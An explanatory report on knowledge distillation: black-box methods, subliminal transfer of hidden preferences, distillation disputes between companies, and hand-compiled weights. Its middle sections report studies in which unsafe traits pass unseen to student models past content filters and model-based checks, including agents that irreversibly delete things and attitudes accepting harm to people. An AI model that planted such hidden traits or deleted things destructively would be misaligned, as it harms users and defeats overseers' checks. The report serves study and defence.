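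This strongly supports the idea that a distiller can ignore how the teacher encodes its knowledge, because the only relevant fact about the teacher is its average error, which anyone can measure from its predictions. However, all of these models had the same basic architecture and learned from the same kind of text. Two teachers with very different designs might have the same average error and still produce different students.

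Busbridge and colleagues found that, past a certain point, a student model got worse as its teacher improved, because the teacher's predictions became too hard to imitate. That point depended on how well the student could learn the task by itself, not just on the difference in size between the two models.

They also worked out when distillation is worth the compute. For example, a student with 1 billion weights might learn from 100 billion tokens, using a teacher with 10 billion weights that trained on 200 billion tokens. Running a network takes roughly two operations per weight per token, and training it takes roughly six. Training the student then takes $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and running the teacher to get its probabilities takes $2 \times 10^{21}$. Training the teacher takes $1.2 \times 10^{22}$, 20 times as much as training the student.

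Distillation saves computation mainly for people who already have a teacher model. Busbridge and colleagues found that when someone wants only one student and must also train the teacher, ordinary training gives a better model for the same computation. Even when the teacher already exists, ordinary training catches up once the student has enough data.

### Black-box methods in 2026

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, found that in mathematics a student that sees only the teacher's text does better than one that sees the teacher's probabilities. For each problem, the teacher writes four solutions and the student writes eight. The teacher compares all twelve and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It then checks each of the student's solutions against the rubric, and the reward for reinforcement learning is the weighted share of criteria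 that the solution meets.

One problem, for instance, is to find when 2024 divides $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$. It never does, because the first three terms equal $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the total is odd. An attempt with this factorization but an incomplete proof met criteria worth 17 of 22 points. Another, with an invented derivation and a guess of 337, got 5. When the researchers asked for a single overall mark instead, the two attempts received 0.70 and 0.55, which gives the student model a much weaker training signal in favor of the better one.

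The student in the main comparison was Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion weights, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions.

| Training | What the student learns from | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Teacher's text | 17.3 |
| Standard scoring of the student's attempts | Teacher's probabilities | 32.8 |
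| ExOPD, a newer variant | Teacher's probabilities | 35.3 |
| Rubrics | Teacher's text | 45.9 |
| Teacher itself | | 56.5 |

To explain the result, Hong and colleagues took a fixed set of attempts and calculated how often a correct one scored higher than an incorrect one. This happened 90 percent of the time with rubrics but only 35 percent of the time with the teacher's probabilities, which is worse than chance. The probabilities seem to be higher for attempts worded the way the teacher would word them, even if the reasoning is wrong. Ishmam and Marino found a similar problem with fine-tuning.

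The result doesn't mean that text contains more information than probabilities, because the teacher in the rubric method does far more work than one that only scores tokens. It solves the problem several times, compares the solutions and checks each attempt. The main comparison also lacks a student trained only with rewards for right answers, so it is hard to say how much the teacher added. Some of the gain may have come from bringing out abilities the student already had, because Qwen3 models can reason at length before they answer and this student had that mode switched off.

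Rubrics did less well in an independent test on longer tasks. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared five black-box methods on tasks such as programming, shopping and building web pages. The student, which also had 4 billion weights, started at an average of 45.3 percent. Rubrics raised this to 49.6, and the best of the five methods reached 51.2. Reinforcement learning on the tasks' own rewards, with no teacher, reached 54.2.

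Luo and colleagues did better by letting the student ask a stronger model for advice while it worked. The method keeps a record of each successful attempt in which the student took advice. When the student later tries the same task alone, a second copy of it is given that record and scores every token the student writes. Training moves the student towards what it would have written with the record. Combined with task rewards, this brought the student's score to 59.8 percent without help during the test, compared with 80.7 percent for the teacher.

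Each paper reports that its own method performed best, which is common when researchers choose the tasks and tune the competing methods themselves. The ranking may well change on other tasks.

### What the student's builder needs

None of these builders needed to know how the teacher model stores its knowledge. With black-box access, they couldn't have looked at its weights.

- A trained teacher. Its outputs are informative only because someone has already paid for its data and training.
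- Suitable prompts. ChatGPT's imitators improved on factual questions only when their training data contained such questions. Choosing prompts on which teacher and student disagree sounds like a good strategy, but Hasan found that it didn't consistently beat random sampling across a range of subjects.
- A capable base model. A small student gets less from the same teacher, and a teacher that is too strong can even make it worse.

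Distillation is therefore good evidence that people can transfer an ability between models without understanding how it is encoded. It is weaker evidence about how to create an ability. A chain of distilled models must start with a teacher that learned some other way, and R1 got its reasoning from a base model and reinforcement learning. Students sometimes do a little better than their teachers, as in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, but the 2026 students described here remained well below theirs. By the tests for being able to build, distillation mostly reproduces an ability, usually in a smaller and cheaper model.

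Knowing how a teacher model encodes its knowledge might still help people distill it. If they knew what the teacher computes when it solves a problem, they might choose better prompts, write better criteria or recognize which abilities a student has missed. This is speculation, because the studies only compare ways of using a teacher's outputs.

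## What distillation passes on unseen and what it leaves behind

A student model can learn things from its teacher that aren't visible in the teacher's output, so a builder who reads that output and deletes whatever looks unwanted may not remove them. Hinton and colleagues' student learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities its teacher assigned to pictures of other digits. Later experiments found a similar effect in plain text, without any probabilities.

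### A preference in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026, and called it subliminal learning. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Instruct a language model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that isn't simply a list of numbers.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
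5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls much more often than before. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists for each of several animals. After training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights chose the teacher's animal almost 100 percent of the time. Experiments like this usually take tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

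Cloud and colleagues had other language models look for the preference in the lists, but the models didn't find it. When the researchers shuffled the numbers across answers, most of the effect disappeared, so it seemed to depend on how the numbers were arranged and not just on which ones appeared. They also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers, but it did not appear when the teacher and student came from independently initialized models.

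### Why the starting weights matter

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why a shared start helps. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small step $\delta = -\epsilon \nabla L$ to lower its own error $L$. The student then takes a small step to match the teacher's output $f$ on some input $x$. For squared error, the student's step is approximately

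$$\Delta w = \eta\,(\delta\cdot\nabla f(x))\,\nabla f(x), \qquad\text{which changes } L \text{ by } -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,(\delta\cdot\nabla f(x))^2 .$$

This change is never positive, so imitating the teacher on any input, even an unrelated one, either moves the student towards what the teacher learned or leaves it where it was.

The model with two weights is a numerical example of this. Its first training step, on the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) with labels 2 and 3, took its weights from (0,0) to (0.5, 0.3). Used as the teacher, the model now outputs 0.2 for the unrelated input (1,−1). A student that also starts at (0,0) and takes one step towards that output, with a learning rate of 0.1, reaches (0.02, −0.02). Although the student has never seen the teacher's two training examples, its error on them falls from 6.5 to 6.46. A student that starts at (1,−1) outputs 2 for the same input, so the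 same training lowers its output. Its weights move to (0.82, −0.82), and its error on the teacher's examples rises from 5 to 5.20.

The theorem covers a single small step. It guarantees nothing about a long training run once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting weights, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with an experiment that Cloud and colleagues had designed. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits with its ten ordinary outputs. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's ordinary outputs, as *Why Ghost Outputs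 Teach* (2026) emphasizes.

Over 100 runs, the students nevertheless read an average of 55.3 percent of real digits correctly, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 percent. Kitkana and Arora compared each update with the one that would have improved digit reading. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly in the same direction on 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed that shared component, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, about chance, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

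### A direction added to the activations

The theorem shows that a preference can pass through unrelated data, but it doesn't identify what changes inside a language model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that it is mostly one steering vector, a direction that someone can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Other researchers had found such directions for refusal and for character traits, the latter under the name persona vectors. Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector as

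$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\,],$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and the average runs over the number prompts $x$. They computed the student's vector from the change that fine-tuning made to its activations, and found that it came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's.

Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the instruction to prefer an animal was still there. Adding the vector to a model without the instruction produced lists that did transfer the preference. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed over half of the student's new preference.

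These results suggest how training on numbers can pass on a liking for cats. Adding the vector makes the model talk more about cats, which is easy to filter out, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in arbitrary ways. A student with the same internal connections can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, and it acquires the preference as a result. The cat vector affects numbers differently in another model. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from an OLMo model made the numbers written by a Qwen model harder to predict.

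The account also helps explain why some traits don't transfer, which the lists alone did not. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and subliminal learning failed for all four.

Some of the account is in dispute. Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which made transfer 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This result supports the idea that arbitrary connections carry the signal. But their students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had used one to create the teacher's preference, not when they had used an instruction. The two groups calculated their vectors differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

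Asking the teacher questions to measure how strongly it expresses a preference is an easier test and may predict transfer about as well. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the steering vector's strength no longer detectably predicted transfer once they accounted for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference.

### Transfer between different models

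Tang and colleagues also showed that the teacher and student don't need to share starting weights. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with about a billion, which differed in their starting weights, training text or the order of that text. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

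| Models | What differs between teacher and student | Students above every control (percent) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Nothing | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Order of the training text | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Both | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Nothing | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Training text | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Starting weights | 48 | 3.4 |
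| OLMo | Both | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance, but transfer between different models was usually small. The last column overstates the typical gain because it leaves out the less successful students. In Pythia, the largest gains between different models often came after long fine-tuning that also made the student worse at predicting text.

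Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number, regardless of order. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in these frequencies. The lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A reader could count the numbers but could not tell from the counts which animal preference they transmit.

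The theorem therefore describes one way a trait can spread, and there are probably others. The large gap between the first row for each family and the rest suggests that a shared encoding still matters a lot for this kind of data.

### Agents that delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a preference that, unlike one for an animal, could do damage. They trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks whose correct answer was to delete something, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. They then tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or choose a reversible action.

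The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. The three training runs gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. Some of the increase was unrelated to deletion. Students scored 6.9 percent when their teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, and 16.4 percent when it had learned random harmless tasks. The training plans were short and went straight to an action, which seems to have made students act before investigating.

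A second test let the models investigate before acting and carried out their actions in a simulated environment. The biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of its attempts, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model and 11.2 percent for the student of the reversible teacher. This is better evidence that the tendency to delete had itself transferred.

Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the destructive bias from teacher to student. A language model that checked the filtered plans for destructive intent removed one of 1,200, and the average destructive rate did not fall. The original filter may have passed on information. It discarded 39 to 84 percent of the teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks could reflect the bias even if every remaining plan was harmless. But the filter kept most plans from larger teachers, and their students still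 became more destructive.

### Imprinting through correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used correct answers to science and reasoning questions, which are more ordinary training data than random numbers or the plans of an agent prone to deleting things. They made two variants of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one more willing than the original to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a business goal, and one less willing. They kept only questions that every variant could answer correctly, and trained students from other model lines on the answers.

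The students generally improved on science questions, and their decisions about harm became more like their teacher's. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harmful option in new business scenarios.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher (percent) | Unmodified teacher (percent) | Harm-avoiding teacher (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

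Tang and Yen call this imprinting. Its strength depended on which teacher and student models they paired. When they used variants of a Mistral model as teachers, the Granite students barely differed from one another.

About 2 percent of the tokens accounted for a substantial part of the effect. The two teachers would have written different tokens at these points, given the same preceding text. Many of the tokens were ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When the researchers excluded them from training, the gap between students of the two modified teachers fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random tokens did not reduce the gap for Granite and hardly changed it for Qwen. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the gap either.

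Imprinting is easier to explain than the transfer of a preference through numbers, because written reasoning can express subtle attitudes that many models interpret similarly. It may be close to ordinary imitation. The result for the builder is still much the same, since the student learns from correct answers that look harmless and changes in a way that nobody requested.

### Abilities that stay behind

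A student can also lack something that its teacher still has. Developers sometimes try to remove an ability from a model by fine-tuning the model until its outputs no longer show that ability, which is called unlearning. A little further training usually brings the ability back, so the weights must still hold much of it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, examined this with a 100-million-weight model trained on English and Korean and a second model trained only on English. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on text in both languages closely matched those of the English-only model, then trained a new, randomly initialized network to match the same outputs. All three models behaved almost identically. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the new network learned it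 about as slowly as the English-only model.

In practice there is no English-only model, because unlearning is meant to avoid having to train one. Lee and colleagues therefore applied standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a fresh network. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without Korean. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. It worked less well when the unlearning method had left more of the unwanted ability visible in the teacher's outputs.

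Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation. The student starts from

$$w = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher's weights to discard. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more computation for the repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, it made knowledge relevant to weapons harder to restore but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 percent on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they used too little data for the repair.

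This fits the theorem on shared starting weights. A student that begins with the teacher's weights already has the hidden ability, or can move towards it easily, whereas a student with fresh weights has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs. But Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, so fresh weights don't guarantee that a student picks up nothing hidden from its teacher.

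### What the builder still controls

Lee and colleagues' three models gave nearly the same answers, but one could recover Korean far more easily because of what its weights still held. A network's outputs therefore don't fully show what it has learned, so a builder who distills an ability can't be sure what else the student has acquired.

The available precautions don't require reading the weights. A builder can test the teacher for unwanted preferences, start the student from fresh weights, and test the student on ambiguous tasks. Researchers also identified the tokens that carried much of the imprinting without reading the weights, by comparing two teachers' predictions. This supports the moderate claim that builders need only the recipe, at least for capability.

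Such tests can find only the traits that someone thinks to look for. Understanding how traits are encoded might help find others. Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which researchers identified a model's new preference by comparing its activations before and after subliminal training. Knowledge like this would give a builder more control over what a student learns, though none of these studies used it to make a student more capable.

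## Distillation between competing companies

AI companies sell answers from models whose weights they keep secret, and a competitor can train its own model on those answers. Since 2025, American companies and agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. If the accusations are true, these cases show roughly how far experienced developers can get with another model's outputs alone. But nobody designed them as experiments, and much of the evidence comes from the accusers.

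### The accusations and the replies

In January 2025, OpenAI said that groups in China were trying to replicate American models by distillation, and that it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so. DeepSeek did not immediately answer questions about this, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* (2025).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. The company attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Most of the exchanges concerned programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's included some in which Claude graded answers against rubrics. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's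 release.

Anthropic's September 2026 report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (unwire.hk, 2026) lists these numbers by company but gives none for two of the seven, MiniMax and SenseTime.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
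| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | | over 3.4 million (June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 (March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

These counts are a poor measure of training data. Some of the exchanges answered live questions from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic alleges that the two companies also trained on the answers, but it can't see how many they kept.

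On 8 September 2026, the NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory with CISA and the FBI. According to MeriTalk, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. These figures are imprecise, since "billions" and "millions" can each describe amounts that differ a hundredfold.

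OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), published on 30 September, described attempts in July to obtain the hidden reasoning of the company's models, including 16,000 requests over two days. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and did not say how often they worked or which models they targeted.

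The evidence for the October claims is weaker still. The news site The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) found no published logs, account records or training data confirming the story, and none of the three companies had confirmed it.

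Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the American accusations groundless. Alibaba did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment.

A seller's logs record how many answers it sent and can help identify the buyer. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. The logs don't show whether the buyer trained on the answers or whether the training helped.

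### Uses that nobody disputes

Some developers have published accounts of using other companies' models in training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a November 2026 investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice exists, including inside a large company, but they cover particular projects and don't explain how any company built its best model.

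Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. If builders got more from studying weights than from outputs, one would expect them to study the weights of these models, but the report describes Thinking Machines using other models to generate training data.

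Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Reuters in 2025 that learning from rivals was "par for the course", and compared it to carmakers buying and examining one another's engines. The comparison is slightly inexact because a carmaker can take the engine apart, whereas a company that distills Claude doesn't see its internal workings.

### How much the outputs are worth

The CISA advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. CISA said when announcing it that the companies gain capabilities faster and at lower cost, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* (2026). The agencies that issued the advisory also argue that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.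 An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, made a rough estimate of the quantities in February 2026, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For the 16.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax, that makes

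$$16.4 \times 10^6 \times (10{,}000 \text{ to } 25{,}000) \approx 164 \text{ to } 410 \text{ billion tokens},$$

which he rounded to 150 to 400 billion. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable, so this was enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges he considered negligible. He concluded that distillation was probably not a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies could do.

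The September figures are much larger. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the number that Lambert dismissed. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 data. Even 150,000 good examples may matter for some purposes, since DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on only 800,000 samples.

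Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) came out before Anthropic published the larger figures, but its main argument doesn't depend on volume. Lambert explains that the outputs of a stronger model mostly go into fine-tuning, an early step in turning a base model into a finished one. These datasets have contained about a million prompts. After fine-tuning, builders still have to produce and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning, where most of the computation goes into the model's own attempts. Another company's model can't supply those attempts. It could grade them, but Lambert thinks this would add little and that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders.

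He gives two more reasons to doubt that access to the best American models matters so much. First, the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and open projects have had trouble improving their student models by switching to stronger teachers. Second, reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, so fine-tuning contributes a smaller share. He expects distillation to help most when a company enters a field where it has little training data of its own. His example is a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

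Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, had reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. He calls distilled data a "cold start". Worked solutions from a stronger model are a cheap way to get a model to succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that there are other ways. A developer can also let the model attempt each problem many times, keep the attempts that a checking program accepts, train on those and repeat. In Millidge's experience, the harder problems come later, such as building a wide range of training tasks that the model can't cheat on, and each company has to solve those itself.

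Millidge also objects to treating distillation as something only Chinese companies do. American companies pay human experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could do the same in China, but he suspects they prefer to query models because it is much cheaper. Zyphra also queries models.

DeepSeek's own results are harder to reconcile with Millidge's emphasis on reinforcement learning, because its model with 32 billion weights did much better after distillation than after reinforcement learning alone. If that holds for larger models, the cold start contributes more than Millidge thinks. His argument is strongest for companies that can afford very long reinforcement learning on large models, but he offers no measurements for them.

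The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. The agencies stress time and money, and Lambert agrees that distillation is a shortcut to more computing power, because buying answers is easier than buying a large cluster of chips. The shortcut can save a company a lot of time and money even if the company would have reached the same result without it. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House conceded that the resulting models don't replicate the full capabilities of American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports, and both Lambert and Millidge build models with synthetic data.

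### Why companies hide the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic now show users a summary of the trace instead of the original. OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) that traces can contain information the final answer leaves out, which makes traces especially valuable for training another model.

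Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 337. A student model trained on the answer alone has three digits to predict and no indication of how to find them. A trace of the teacher model's reasoning might run to thousands of tokens and include the choice of method, the calculations, and a failed attempt with its correction. The student can be trained to predict each of these. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes the solutions that DeepSeek took from R1 as traces of this kind, with false starts and corrections included. Lambert believes that data from American models would be very hard to train on without the traces.

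OpenAI tested how much the exact trace adds by training two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact traces, and the other saw what a user normally sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after further training it stayed ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* (2026) identifies the further training as reinforcement learning.

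OpenAI takes the result as a reason to protect traces. The result also gives some support to Lambert and Millidge, because reinforcement learning removed much of the early advantage. It is also evidence against the idea that visible outputs are nearly useless without the trace. The study compares two kinds of data from a teacher, so it doesn't measure how much better either student did than it would have without a teacher.

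Companies work to hide reasoning traces, which suggests they think the traces contain much of the transferable value. This is only evidence of what they believe, and they have other reasons to hide traces, such as the concern that a copy will lack the original's safeguards. A trace gives an outsider a closer view of how the teacher solves a problem than an answer does. But it is still an output, and a builder can train on it without knowing what happened in the teacher's weights.

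### The comparison that is missing

To measure what the disputed data contributed, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, put both versions through the same reinforcement learning, and test them. No public study has done this. The accused companies have the data and the training programs, but publishing such a comparison would mean admitting they used the data. The accusers can see only the finished models, whose quality also depends on engineers, chips and other data.

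Similarities between models can be evidence that one was trained on another's text, but they don't show how much that text improved it. For example, some Chinese models have called themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. A clean comparison of models trained with and without distillation would also be hard to arrange because, as Millidge points out, reasoning traces are now all over the internet, and a model can learn from them even if its builder never queried another company's model.

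Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent, though it called the evidence early. A cut of that size might have provided a rough test, since it should noticeably slow the Chinese companies if distillation is the core of their progress, and make little difference if Lambert and Millidge are right. But according to the anonymous sources behind the GPT-6 Astra reports, the companies turned to OpenAI's models instead.

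## Weights written or edited by hand

When people write a network's weights by hand, there is no training, so whatever the network can do comes from their knowledge of what each weight should be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the normal situation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People who write weights by hand do specify what a network knows, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether understanding how weights encode knowledge lets anyone build a network.

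### A program compiled into weights

A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token through two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers change each token's list separately. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions match these layers. Elementwise instructions correspond to feed-forward layers, and two other instructions, "select" and "aggregate", together correspond to attention. "Select" marks which tokens each token should take information from, and "aggregate" averages a value over the marked tokens.

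Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. One of their examples calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Suppose the input is x, a, c, x, after a marker that opens the sequence.

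1. A feed-forward layer writes a 1 for every x and a 0 for every other letter, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention layer has to make each letter look at itself and the letters before it. The compiler writes this rule into the weights as a table, with a 1 for each pair of positions the rule allows and a 0 for the rest, and multiplies it by 100. The letter c therefore gives scores of 100 to x, a and c, and 0 to the final x. The opening marker gets 50, so that it receives attention only from tokens that select nothing else.
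3. Attention turns these scores into shares with the exponential formula that classifiers use for probabilities. A gap of 50 or more is so large that x, a and c get a third each and the others get practically nothing. The average for c is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1/3.

The full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network uses 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, and two hold the results of the first and last lines. Each number has a known meaning because the compiler reserves a separate place for every variable.

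This makes compiled networks wasteful. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they often have more layers than they need and much longer lists than ordinary transformers. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the 14 numbers into six without hurting performance. They did the same to a program that sorts numbers, and the compressed network still sorted almost perfectly. But it no longer used a separate slot for each possible target position, as the compiler had, and apparently stored each item's target position as a single number instead. Training changed the encoding even though its objective included matching the original network layer by layer.

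A task with a short program also isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations, so it may not find the simple one. Weiss and colleagues got around this by writing a RASP program for a counting task and training a small transformer to match the program's attention patterns as well as the right answers. The network reached 99.9 percent accuracy on the test.

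A programmer can already solve all these tasks in a few lines of code. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. The reason, according to Weiss and colleagues, is that people can't write a strong language model in any programming language, so there is no program to translate into weights.

### Curve detectors copied from a trained network

A trained network might supply the missing program if someone could read it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried to read a small part of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They studied ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation, and worked out how earlier layers build them. Simple edge filters combine into detectors for short line segments, these into detectors for longer lines and slight curves, and these into the curve detectors. The ten curve detectors are roughly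 rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one covers most of the rest.

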